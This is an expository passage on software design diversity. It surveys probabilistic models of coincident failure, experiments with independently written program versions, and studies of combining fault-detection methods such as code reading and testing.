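P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. If A and B are the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, and the formula is Eckhardt and Lee's.

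Suppose each method in the earlier example now has its own hard 1% of inputs. The table gives the joint failure rate for different amounts of overlap between these sets. Each program still fails on 5,990 inputs in a million, so the joint failure rate predicted under independence stays at 36 in a million.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Inputs per million on which both fail | Compared with independence |
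|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.3 times |
| 1% | 36 | the same |
| 10% | 260 | 7 times |
| 50% | 1,256 | 35 times |
| 100% | 2,501 | 70 times |

If no input is hard for both methods, the programs fail together less often than independent programs would. This advantage disappears if just one in a hundred of A's hard inputs is also hard for B, which is the overlap we would expect if the two sets of hard inputs were unrelated. Depending on the overlap, the joint failure rate can range from about a third of the independent figure to 70 times it.

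Forced diversity can still greatly reduce joint failures even when failures remain correlated. Cutting the overlap from 100% to 10% makes joint failures almost ten times rarer, although they are still seven times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

Independence isn't always a good target, either. Suppose programs written by method A fail only on a certain 1% of inputs, and each of those inputs makes 1% of the programs fail. Method B is much less reliable. Each input makes 5% of its programs fail, except for a different 1% of inputs, which make half of them fail. An A program and a B program fail together on 5.0 inputs in a million, slightly fewer than the 5.45 expected if their failures were independent. Two A programs fail together on only one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues warn against choosing a pair of methods only because their failures are uncorrelated.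 They also warn against assuming that the two best methods make the best pair, since two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can do better together.

The same mathematics applies to methods of finding faults, with the faults replacing the inputs.

### Where the hard inputs lie

The theory doesn't show how to find two methods with a negative covariance. Estimating θA(x) would mean commissioning many programs by method A and running them all on x, then doing the same for method B, which no ordinary project can afford. Littlewood and colleagues point out that managers rarely know the strengths of the methods available to them. When they do, they know which mistakes a method makes more or less likely, but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. Choices also interact, so knowing that two languages differ usefully, and that two ways of testing do, doesn't settle which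 combination of language and testing is best.

Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two existing sets of programs. The correlation was positive in the 1986 data. It was negative in an experiment where Knight and Ammann had planted errors in the programs, so negative correlation is possible. But Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

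Some engineers go further and give the versions different inputs. One half of a reactor's protection system might order a shutdown based on temperature, and the other half based on pressure. Their failures may still be correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, assume that the two programs fail independently for any given combination of temperature and pressure. Even then, the failure rates multiply only if the difficulty of the temperature readings is uncorrelated with the difficulty of the pressure readings. That would be so if temperature and pressure varied independently, but in a reactor they are unlikely to, so a state that is difficult for one program may also be difficult for the other. Littlewood and his colleagues still recommend the practice, but they conclude that an assessor would have to measure the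 dependence, which is about as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system from scratch.

Independence is certain in one case, when every input is equally hard for one of the two methods. The covariance is then zero, whatever the other method's difficulty function. For example, an alarm that goes off on the toss of a coin misses half of all emergencies, but its misses are independent of any other alarm's.

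This helps when an assessor knows one of the two difficulty functions. In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) studied a reactor with two protection channels, one of which contained software. They could sort emergencies into fewer than twenty types and estimate how often the hardware failed on each, but for the software they had only an overall failure rate. They therefore assumed the worst case, assigning as much of the software's failure rate as possible to the type of emergency on which the other channel's hardware was weakest, then to the next weakest, until they had assigned all of it.

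For example, suppose 1% of emergencies are of a rare type. The hardware fails on 1% of these and on 0.01% of the rest, and the software fails on 1 in 1,000 emergencies overall. Multiplying the two average failure rates gives 0.2 joint failures per million emergencies. If all the software's failures fall on the rare type, the rate is 10 per million. The assessor doesn't know the true rate, but it can't exceed 10 per million if the hardware and software fail independently within each type.

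### Averages and particular pairs

These formulas describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written, but a regulator has to judge one specific pair. Popov and Strigini (1998) address how to predict the behavior of such a pair in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*.

For a specific pair, a record of ones and zeros replaces each difficulty function, and the covariance between the two records depends on which faults the two programs contain. The average covariance can therefore be positive even when many pairs never fail together, as in the 1986 data. One such pair is not enough to infer that the average pair is independent or better. Eckhardt and Lee compare that inference to calling a coin biased after two heads in two tosses.

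The average may also be the wrong measure. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a second version only halves the average failure rate but lowers the failure rate an assessor can promise with 99% confidence by a factor of ten. This could happen if the better programs all shared a few faults, while the worse programs' additional faults were scattered over different inputs. The second version would then do little for a typical system but would protect against an unusually bad one.

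Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, show that multiplying probabilities gives a valid bound on the risk that a pair's failure rate exceeds some limit. A pair that fails only when both programs fail can't have a higher failure rate than its better member, so it exceeds the limit only if both programs do. If the teams really worked separately, the two programs' failure rates are independent of each other, even though their failures aren't. So if one program in ten fails more often than once in 1,000 inputs, at most one pair in a hundred does.

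Breaking down a finished pair's test results by class of input can also narrow the uncertainty. In later work with John May and Silke Kuball, Popov and Strigini estimated upper and lower bounds on a pair's reliability from how each program's failure rate varies between classes. For example, suppose half of a flight control program's inputs come from landing and half from cruising. Version A fails on 1% of landing inputs and 0.01% of cruising inputs, and version B does the reverse. Each fails on about 0.5% of all inputs, so judging by these overall rates alone, they could fail together on as many as 0.5%. But within each class they can't fail together more often than the better version fails, so they fail together on at most 0.01% of all inputs, whether or not their failures are independent.

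### What happens when versions share their tests

Difficulty changes as programmers test and repair their programs. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) examined how this affects the dependence between versions. They assumed that testers recognize every wrong answer and repair every fault behind it without creating new ones.

Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly drawn program still fails on input x after testing with a particular set of test cases t. Let ζ(x) be its average over all the sets that testers might have used, which makes it the difficulty of x after testing. If each version has its own independently chosen test set, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². Testing has changed the difficulty function, but the versions still fail independently on any given input. If they share a test set, the probability is

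P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

where T is the randomly chosen test set and the variance is over the sets that testers might have chosen. The extra term arises because a test set that fails to expose a fault in one version is also likely to fail to expose it in the other. It comes on top of the variance in difficulty between inputs, so the shared tests add a second source of dependence.

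In the example with the hard 1% of inputs, suppose the same fault causes every failure there, and testers find it as soon as they test a hard input. A set of 69 random test cases has an even chance of including a hard input. The table shows how often programs still fail on a hard input after testing.

| Testing | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| A separate set of 69 cases for each version | 25% | 6.25% |
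| The same 69 cases for both | 25% | 12.5% |
| The same 138 cases for both | 12.5% | 6.25% |

Sharing the 69 cases makes joint failure twice as common but leaves each version exactly as reliable as separate tests would, so an assessor who looked at the versions one at a time would see no difference. The last row shows that running both sets on both versions gives the same joint failure rate as separate testing and halves each version's failure rate, so sharing isn't necessarily a mistake. Popov and Littlewood therefore recommend running all the test cases on every version if they are expensive to create and cheap to run, and giving each version its own cases if running them is the main expense.

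When the versions come from different methods, a covariance replaces the extra variance, and it could be negative. If it were, sharing tests would make the pair more reliable as well as cheaper to test. Popov and Littlewood don't know what conditions would make the covariance negative and doubt that this is realistic, since the same tests act on the same kinds of fault.

Their analysis also applies to testing versions by comparing their outputs. In the worst case, two versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong answer, so comparison never exposes their joint failures. It removes only the failures where the other version gives the correct answer, which makes each version more reliable but not the pair. Eventually both versions fail on exactly the same inputs.

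Popov and Littlewood suggest that other kinds of contact work like shared tests. If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and the managers send every team the same clarification, the effect is like running a few common test cases on all the versions. If the clarification is wrong, every version will fail on the inputs it affects.

### When forcing diversity is sure to help

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, generalized this analysis to anything uncertain that affects both teams. They call such things common influences. Examples include a shared set of tests, a change to the specification and a client who moves the deadline. Once the value of every common influence is known, the two programs again fail independently on any given input. Before then, each input has a covariance of its own, which comes from the influences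 pushing both teams' difficulties up or down together. The average of these covariances is a third term in the joint failure rate:

P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + average covariance from common influences

They then looked for changes to a project that can't make the pair worse on average. One is to choose each team's method separately when the two teams would otherwise share one. For example, if both teams would have used one compiler picked at random from several suitable ones, it is better to pick one at random for each team. This reduces a variance to zero without changing either program's failure rate. The result about shared tests is a special case.

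For teams that use different methods, separation is sure to help only if the shared influence never gives the two teams' difficulties a negative covariance, for any input and any values of the other influences. Salako and Strigini think a deadline meets this condition, because more time makes every input easier for both teams. In practice, it is hard to change the influence without changing something else. A manager might avoid a shared deadline by buying one version off the shelf, but that version comes from a different development process and may be less reliable.

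Their result on forced diversity extends one by Littlewood and Miller to teams with common influences. If two programs by method A fail together as often, on average, as two programs by method B, then one program by each method fails together no more often than either of those pairs. This follows from the fact that (θA − θB)² can't be negative. Multiplying it out and averaging gives

E[θAθB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²])

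so the mixed pair is at least as good as the average of the two unmixed ones. A manager who can't tell which method is better, and would otherwise pick one of them at random for both teams, loses nothing on average by using one of each. The condition matters, though. If A is clearly better, the mixed pair can be worse than two A programs, as in the example of the sloppy method. Littlewood and colleagues describe Eckhardt and Lee's formula as the most pessimistic case within Littlewood and Miller's. That is true for methods that are equally good in this sense, but a badly chosen second method can do worse.

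Popov and colleagues examine the same choice without assuming that the methods are equally good. Suppose method B is ten times as likely as method A to produce a program that fails more often than some limit allows. In the worst case, a pair exceeds the limit whenever both of its programs do. Teams that choose their own methods may both choose B, and forcing diversity prevents this. By this worst-case measure, forcing is better unless the teams would have chosen A more than 76% of the time. If they would always have chosen A, forcing one of them to use B makes the pair ten times as likely to exceed the limit.

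Complete isolation is not necessarily best. Boeing decided against writing diverse software for its 777 airliner because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini object to treating this as a choice between complete isolation and no diversity. Extra testing on shared cases can make two versions more alike and still make the pair more reliable, as in the last row of the testing table. Managers can also use a common influence to make the versions differ, for instance by letting both teams choose their algorithms as long as they choose different ones.

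These results rank the options but don't show how much better one is than another. Popov and colleagues conclude that the existing models can't predict how much a particular way of forcing diversity will help, and Salako and Strigini leave the question to experiments.

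## Later studies of programs written by people

### Twenty versions of a navigation program

In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored an experiment on a program closer to real aerospace work than Knight and Leveson's launch decision. Twenty pairs of graduate students from four universities each had ten weeks to write part of an aircraft's navigation system in Pascal. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991) compared the failure rates of single versions with those of voting systems. Its authors included Knight and Kelly, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute about the 1986 experiment.

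The program calculates a vehicle's acceleration from eight accelerometers fixed to the four faces of a half-octahedron. Acceleration has only three components, so the program can still calculate it when several sensors fail, provided it identifies the broken ones. After 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests, the researchers ran the versions on 920,746 further inputs. Only seven of the 20 versions were right every time, and up to eight versions failed on the same input.

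The researchers sorted the inputs into six states by how many sensors had failed beforehand and whether another failed during the test. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the average failure rates in each state. The last column below shows the majority-vote failure rate expected if versions failed independently, calculated as 3p² − 2p³, where p is the single-version rate.

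| Sensors already broken | Another breaks during the test | One version: failures per million | Vote of three: failures per million | Gain from voting | Vote of three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 0.016 |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 | 122 |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 4.9 | 0.021 |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 | 2,462 |

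If the six states count equally, one version failed on about 6,000 inputs per million and a vote of three failed on about 450, which is 13 times fewer. At the overall rate of 0.006, the formula gives 108 per million, so the vote failed about four times as often as it would have if the versions had failed independently. Differences between the states account for nearly all of this excess, since independent failures within each state would have given an average of 431 per million. A sensor that broke during the test made the task harder for every team's program at once, which is the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee had described.

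In the four easier states, however, the vote failed 200 to 4,000 times as often as independence predicts, which implies a correlation of at least 0.07 to 0.16 between two versions' failures. These states hardly affect the average because failures in them were rare. But a real aircraft presumably spends most of its time with all its sensors working, and in that state a vote of three versions was only about four times better than a single version.

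The near-perfect match with independence in the last state is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the formula assumes equally reliable versions. One wrongly initialized variable in version 7 caused more than half of all the failures in the experiment. When versions are that unequal, independence would produce fewer joint failures than the formula gives.

Bishop attributes most of the joint failures to near-identical faults, caused by misunderstandings of the specification or of the problem. There were seven such faults, and the most widespread occurred in five versions. The specification was poor enough that each team sent the coordinators an average of 150 questions. But two quite different faults in the part of the program that identifies broken sensors also produced many joint failures. Using a broken sensor or rejecting a good one makes the acceleration wrong,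 and both mistakes are most likely to show up when a sensor's status changes.

Published estimates of the gain from voting differ widely. Bishop reports that, on average, a vote of three versions failed only four times less often than a single version. He found that 60% to 80% of the groups of three, depending on the state, masked every failure, while a tenth of the groups reduced failures by 20% or less. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, fit a model to the data and estimate an 80- to 330-fold gain. They also give a single-version failure rate of 0.069, which can't be right, because 20 versions failing that often would have produced over a million failures and they count fewer than 100,000.

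### The same specification seventeen years later

Cai and colleagues returned to the NASA data because 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had written the same program in 2002. The teams wrote in C and worked from a corrected version of the specification. Each team had twelve weeks, and its program had to pass about 1,200 tests, including those NASA had used for certification.

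Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to cut each sensor reading down to the required 12 bits. In both projects, the most common shared faults were in the routine that prepares numbers for the display, which was clearly specified and one of the easiest parts of the program. Cai and colleagues suggest that programmers neglected it because it looked simple. An input can therefore have a high difficulty, in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, without requiring difficult programming.

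The tests removed these shared faults. When the researchers then ran the 34 programs on 100,000 new random inputs, 30 of them never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in all. Two of them failed together on 57 inputs, and no input caused more than two to fail.

Based on the versions' failure counts, we would expect about 63 joint failures if the versions failed independently, and there were 57. But the pairs differed widely. Versions 22 and 34 failed together on 25 inputs, three times the expected number, and versions 29 and 34 on 32, slightly fewer than expected. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, though we would expect about 17 joint failures. All the joint failures involved version 34, whose programmers had written the answers to particular test cases into the code.

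In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, three versions were about 460 times as reliable as one. Cai and colleagues calculate a gain of about 15,000 because they divide the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But each pair of versions belongs to 32 of those groups, and a majority vote fails in all 32 when the pair does. The corrected gain is still the largest in any of these experiments, and Cai and colleagues credit the clearer specification, better teaching and a more orderly process. The figure is based on only four faulty programs, one of them very badly written, so another set of 34 could easily have given a different number.

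### Thousands of programs from an online judge

A few dozen versions of one program are too few to show how the gain from a second version depends on the quality of the first. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) worked with the 2.5 million programs submitted by May 2004 to the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid. Anyone could submit a program for one of about 1,500 problems and learn whether it was correct. Half of the programmers lived in Asia and a quarter in Europe, and most were of student age.

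In the problem van der Meulen studied most closely, a program receives two whole numbers, i and j. Each whole number between them starts a sequence. If a number in the sequence is odd, the next is three times that number plus one; if it is even, the next is half of it. The sequence ends when it reaches 1, and the program must return the length of the longest one. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) reports 36,123 programs for this problem.

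Van der Meulen ran each program on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50. He used only each author's first attempt, because later attempts by the same person tend to repeat the same mistakes, and left out programs that failed on every input. The most common fault came from misreading the specification, which requires the longest sequence between "any two numbers i and j" but doesn't state that i may be larger than j. In the groups of programs he classified, a third of the first attempts didn't allow for this, and this fault alone makes a program fail on 49% of the test inputs.

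For each input, he calculated the share of programs that failed. This gave him a measured difficulty function, which earlier researchers had only been able to theorize about. He then used Eckhardt and Lee's formula to calculate how often two programs drawn at random would fail together, without running them in pairs. He discarded the least reliable programs, recalculated, and repeated this until only very reliable ones remained.

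The gain from a second version is the failure rate of one program divided by the joint failure rate of two, which equals one divided by the chance that the second program fails when the first has. If failures were independent, the gain would be 20 for programs that fail on 1 input in 20, and 2,000 for programs that fail on 1 in 2,000. Van der Meulen's unreliable collections came close to the gain expected under independence. Once the average program failed on fewer than about 1 input in 200, however, the gain levelled off near 100, meaning that when one program failed, the other also failed about 1% of the time, no matter how reliable the programs became.

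A simple model helps explain this. Suppose all failures come from one fault that is present in a share q of programs and affects a share f of inputs. One program then fails at a rate of qf and two fail together at a rate of q²f, so the gain is 1/q, which depends on how common the mistake is among programmers but not on how many inputs it affects. Discarding the worst programs removes the faults that affect many inputs, but the other faults may be just as common among the remaining programs. In van der Meulen's collections, the fault about the order of i and j was the main one when the average failure rate was 5%. At 0.5%, the main faults were loops that skipped the first or last number, and at 0.05% they were mistakes in the calculation, such as giving the sequence that starts at 1 a length of 4.

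He repeated the analysis for sixty more problems, bringing the total to 89,402 programs. For reliable programs, a second version reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100 on average.

### Whether a second language helped

Van der Meulen also used the archive to compare pairs written in one language with pairs written in two. Programmers in C and C++ often got the limits of a loop wrong. Such mistakes were much rarer in Pascal, where the programmer writes "for i := m to n" and the compiler does the counting. The two groups therefore had different difficulty functions, as Littlewood and Miller's theory requires.

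Using different languages helped only a little. A Pascal program paired with one in C or C++ did better than two programs in similar languages when their failure rates were in a middle range. With unreliable programs, every kind of pair failed almost independently, and with very reliable ones, every kind reached roughly the same limit of 100. Changing the language prevents only mistakes that the original language makes easy, not mistakes such as assuming that i is smaller than j.

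Van der Meulen also tried run-time checks, short pieces of code that test whether an answer is plausible. The checks helped less than a second version did, and much less predictably, because it was largely luck whether a check matched the faults programmers had made. But the benefit of the checks didn't shrink as the programs became more reliable.

The archive also has weaknesses. The programs run from tens to a few hundred lines, and nobody supervised the programmers. Some of them used two identities, which van der Meulen estimates raised the number of correct programs by up to about 10%. He found few copies of incorrect programs, so copying can't explain much of the joint failure. The automatic verdicts of such sites can also be wrong. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) reports that the tests had accepted wrong solutions to 43.4% of 939 problems from online judges. Van der Meulen relied on his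 own tests instead, and they showed that the Valladolid site had accepted only a few incorrect programs. But his tests used numbers only up to 50, so they couldn't expose programs that fail only on larger numbers.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that voting systems are the best way to spend money even though their versions fail together more often than they would if failures were independent. He compared several versions of ordinary quality with the best single program that the same effort could produce. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a vote of three ordinary versions fails about 19 times less often than one of them, so a single program would have to be about 19 times better than ordinary to match it. Hatton concluded that this was beyond even the state of the art, and that several versions were the better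 choice, especially where failures are expensive. He also argued that their advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini examined this last claim by simulating better programming. They took the 27 versions from 1986, removed them one at a time, starting with the worst, and recalculated the failure rates of the rest.

| Worst versions removed | One version: failures per million | Vote of three: failures per million | Gain |
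|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 37 | 19 |
| 4 | 190 | 26 | 7 |
| 6 | 120 | 6.4 | 19 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

After an initial fall, the gain rose as Hatton predicted. Removing the best versions instead mostly lowered the gain, from 15 to about 8. The NASA data showed the opposite, with gains of 12 and 64 in the two states where the versions were least reliable and between 2 and 5 in the others. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that better programs can make versions either more or less dependent, and that nobody can tell in advance which.

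Neither set of data is a fair test of the claim, as they admit. The high gains in the 1986 data depend on very few events. The gain of 92, for example, comes from the equivalent of about four inputs on which two of the remaining twelve versions failed together. In the NASA data, the programs are the same in all six states and only the inputs differ, so the comparison shows the effect of easier inputs rather than better programmers. Van der Meulen's much larger collections suggest that the gain rises with reliability for a while, as Hatton expected, and then stops rising.

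Even if voting reduces the failure rate only by a constant factor, it could justify several versions, depending on what else the money could buy. If a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to the effort spent on it, tripling the effort on one program cuts its failure rate to a third. Three versions are then better whenever voting reduces the failure rate by more than a factor of three, as it did in five of the six NASA states. If extra effort is more productive than this, the single program may be better. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes a 2001 article in which Lui Sha compared one reliable program with three voting ones under a limited budget of time and money and almost always preferred the single program.

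Testing gives Hatton's argument some support, because each repair usually improves a program less than the one before. Evidence from professional programmers is scarce. In one experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a second version took over whenever a check rejected the first one's result, and this prevented about 70% of the failures in a system built to commercial standards. They point out that two versions don't cost exactly twice as much as one, because the specification is written only once, though perhaps with more care, and comparing the versions' outputs saves some testing. They don't think existing experiments can settle which approach is cheaper for a given project.

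### Programs in service

Commercial products that do the same job can be treated as versions of one another. Van der Meulen describes a study in which Ilir Gashi examined bug reports for four database servers. Very few of the bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. This is encouraging, but users report only the failures they notice, so wrong answers that look right may go unreported. Hatton and Andy Roberts got a less encouraging result when they compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data. Given the same data and settings, the packages disagreed in the first or second decimal place because of software errors, and the disagreements were not random.

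The best-known systems that deliberately use different versions are in aircraft and railways. Airbus used a pair of programs for the slats and flaps of the A310, and later used software diversity in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340. Bishop describes the later design as a set of self-checking pairs. In each pair, one computer monitors another that runs a different program. If the two disagree by more than a set tolerance, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of programs, takes over. Railway signalling is simpler. In Ericsson's system, used in Sweden, the programs work with yes/no values, such as whether a signal is on, so their outputs can be compared exactly. A signalling system can usually also stop the trains when its programs disagree, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

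In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to a software design fault in such systems. They thought it reasonable to believe that diversity had contributed to this record, but called the evidence weak. Accidents are the wrong events to count, because an accident from this cause requires two versions to fail on the same input, in the same or a compatible way, when no other safeguard works.

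A record with no joint failures is weak evidence that two versions fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues cite an estimate that avionics software fails between once in a million hours and once in 100 million. If two versions each fail once in a million hours, and their failures in any given hour are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. If the second version instead fails 1% of the time when the first does, as in van der Meulen's reliable collections, joint failures are 10,000 times as common, at one in 100 million hours. A fleet that has flown 10 million hours would still have a 90% chance of never having seen one.

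Waiting longer is of limited help. To show with 99% confidence that a system meets the regulators' limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, an assessor would need about 4.6 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,500 years to fly that many.

Disagreements between versions are more common than accidents and would be more informative, but manufacturers have published little data about them. A disagreement can mean that one version has a fault the other lacks, which is the case that diversity is meant to handle, but a temporary hardware fault or a rounding difference between two correct programs can trigger the same alarm. Identical copies would also have survived some of the real software failures. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, and the second copy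 survived 82% of software failures, because many faults cause a failure only when the machine is in a particular state. Two versions giving the same wrong answer is the most dangerous event, and it goes unrecorded because the versions don't disagree.

### What each kind of study can measure

The experiments and the archive can be compared by converting the gain for pairs into a gain for voting. A vote of three fails at most three times as often as a pair that fails only when both versions do, so van der Meulen's factor of 100 for pairs corresponds to a factor of at least 33 for voting. The table also includes a flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, for which Bishop gives the average gain after a first round of acceptance testing.

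| Study | Versions | Inputs per version | Gain from a second version when both must fail | Gain from a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 54 | 19 |
| NASA | 20 | 920,746 | not reported | 13 |
| Iowa and Rockwell | 12 | not reported | not reported | 13 |
| Hong Kong | 34 | 100,000 | about 1,400 | about 460 |
| Online Judge, reliable programs | thousands | 2,500 or more | about 100 | at least 33 |

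In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer for every input and can count every joint failure. But they invent the mix of inputs, and the NASA results show how much that mix matters. With so few versions, one or two bad programs can also determine the result. Versions 3 and 8 produced most of the joint failures between the two universities in 1986, version 7 produced more than half of NASA's failures, and version 34 was involved in every joint failure in Hong Kong.

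Thousands of versions remove that problem and let a researcher see how common each mistake is, but the programs are tiny and the test sets small. With 2,500 inputs, any program that fails at all has a measured failure rate of at least 1 in 2,500. Van der Meulen's most reliable collections therefore consist mainly of correct programs, mixed with a few that fail on a noticeable share of inputs. His data can't show whether the same limit of about 100 holds when all the programs are slightly wrong, each failing perhaps once in a million inputs.

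Service records cover programs written by professionals and running on real inputs. They could show how often versions fail together only if manufacturers logged every disagreement between versions, traced its cause, and compared the versions' outputs with another source of the right answer, such as recorded flight data analysed afterwards.

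## Combining different methods of finding faults

Most software exists in only one version, which its developers search for faults in several ways. Colleagues read the code, testers run it, and tools analyse it without running it. A fault stays in the program only if every method misses it. An audit of an AI model likewise applies several checks to one object, so evidence about combining fault-finding methods is more relevant to it than evidence about redundant programs.

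### How hard each fault is to find

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, replaced the inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory with faults. Let θA(i) be the probability that one application of method A misses fault i. The result can vary between applications because different people may apply the method, or because testers draw different test cases. The method's miss rate is the average of θA over all possible faults, weighted by how likely each is to be in the program.

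The model assumes that two applications of fault-finding methods miss any given fault independently, so the covariance formula for pairs of programs also applies to them, with miss rates in place of failure rates.

Developers who apply the same method twice therefore find fewer faults than independence predicts, unless all faults are equally hard to find. The faults left after the first round are mostly the ones the method is bad at finding, so the second round finds fewer. If a tool gives the same output every time, each fault has a difficulty of 0 or 1 and a second run finds nothing new. Two different methods can find more faults than independence predicts if the faults that are hard to find with one are easy to find with the other.

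To predict reliability instead of the number of faults found, the model weights each fault by its share of the program's failures. An auditor would have to weight traits in a similar way, since missing a harmless quirk matters less than missing a dangerous trait.

If two rounds of method A would leave the program exactly as unreliable as two rounds of method B, then one round of each is better than two of either, by the same inequality that favours mixed pairs of programs. With several methods and a stronger version of this condition, the best plan is to spread the rounds as evenly as possible, so five rounds of three methods should be split two, two and one. The condition rarely holds by accident. Littlewood and colleagues suggest adjusting the effort to make it hold, for example by giving testers more time until testing works as well as reading the code.

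### Checkers and testers on a railway

The data came from an earlier experiment. Researchers visiting railway signalling contractors had noticed that people who read code tended to find different kinds of fault from people who ran functional tests, which check that a program does what it should. But the sites differed in the skill of their staff and the complexity of their work, and they didn't keep the two methods separate. The researchers therefore simulated both tasks on a computer and recruited 88 computer science students, half of whom learned to check code and half to test it. Each student then searched two signalling programs. The researchers had planted eight faults in each program, of the kinds seen at the contractors. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

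The average checker missed 41% of the faults in Program 1 and 44% in Program 2, and the average tester missed 47% and 49%. The table shows how many faults two people would both miss and the correlation φ between their misses.

| Program | Two people | Faults both miss | If independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two checkers | 23.5% | 17.0% | 0.27 |
| 1 | Two testers | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.24 |
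| 1 | One of each | 19.9% | 19.4% | 0.02 |
| 2 | Two checkers | 25.3% | 19.3% | 0.24 |
| 2 | Two testers | 32.9% | 24.3% | 0.34 |
| 2 | One of each | 17.9% | 21.7% | −0.15 |

Two people using the same method missed the same fault 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as independence predicts. A checker and a tester missed the same fault about as often as independence predicts in Program 1, and less often in Program 2. The mixed pair also missed fewer faults than two checkers, although checkers did better than testers individually. One fault in Program 2 escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another escaped 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers.

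Some of this difference depended on the type of fault. Four of the sixteen faults involved a rule for turning the permitted movements of trains into machine-readable labels. Checkers missed these 70% of the time and testers 29%. Checkers missed the other twelve 33% of the time and testers 55%. Within each of these two classes, how hard a fault was to find by checking was almost uncorrelated with how hard it was to find by testing. An assessor who knew only these four averages would therefore have predicted that one checker and one tester together would miss 18.8% of faults, against 18.9% from the full data. Littlewood and colleagues see this as a practical way to make predictions for a new program, because an organisation can estimate how common each class of fault is more easily than how common each individual fault is.

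Class averages underestimate the share of faults that two people using the same method would miss, because they hide how much faults differ within a class. For two testers, the class averages give 24.5% missed, while the full data give 30.6%. In one of the paper's examples, half of a program's faults are of the label type, and the class averages put two testers slightly ahead of a mixed pair, with 19.2% missed against 19.4%. Weighting the sixteen individual faults in the same way puts the mixed pair ahead, with 19.5% missed against 23.4% for the two testers.

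The experiment also favoured mixing because the researchers chose faults that at least one method could detect, while real programs may contain faults that neither can. Adding two such faults to the eight in Program 2 would turn the correlation positive. A checker and a tester would then both miss 34.3% of the faults, compared with 32.8% if their misses were independent. An experiment with planted faults can show how differently two methods treat the faults its designers thought of, but not how many faults neither method can detect.

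### The faults that testing leaves behind

Programmers' own mistakes are a harder test. Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, applied five techniques to separately written versions of a program: voting, run-time checks, testing, code reading, and automatic analysis of data flow. The first report of this work, in 1988, found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused coincident failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense, because people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes that many programmers make. For example, a tester who forgets that three points can lie in a line, forming an angle of 180 degrees, won't write a test for that case.

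A thesis on the same experiment, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, reports that most of the faults found were detected by only one of the five techniques. Independent techniques would produce the same result if each was weak, so this is not strong evidence that the techniques complemented each other. If five techniques each found a random 20% of the faults, just one technique would have detected 61% of the faults found. If each found a random half, the share would be 16%. The count also leaves out every fault that all five missed. The thesis concludes that voting is no substitute for testing, since voting among untested versions may improve reliability too little for serious use.

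Shared faults can be easy to find. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes twenty programs written to do the same job. System testing revealed 61 distinct faults in them, seven of which occurred in similar form in more than one program. One or more of these seven affected as many as 14 components. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

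The two studies disagree about how well testing deals with shared faults in general. But a tester who judges correctness from an ambiguous specification can misread it as easily as a programmer can, and better testing technique won't prevent this mistake.

### Arguments with two legs

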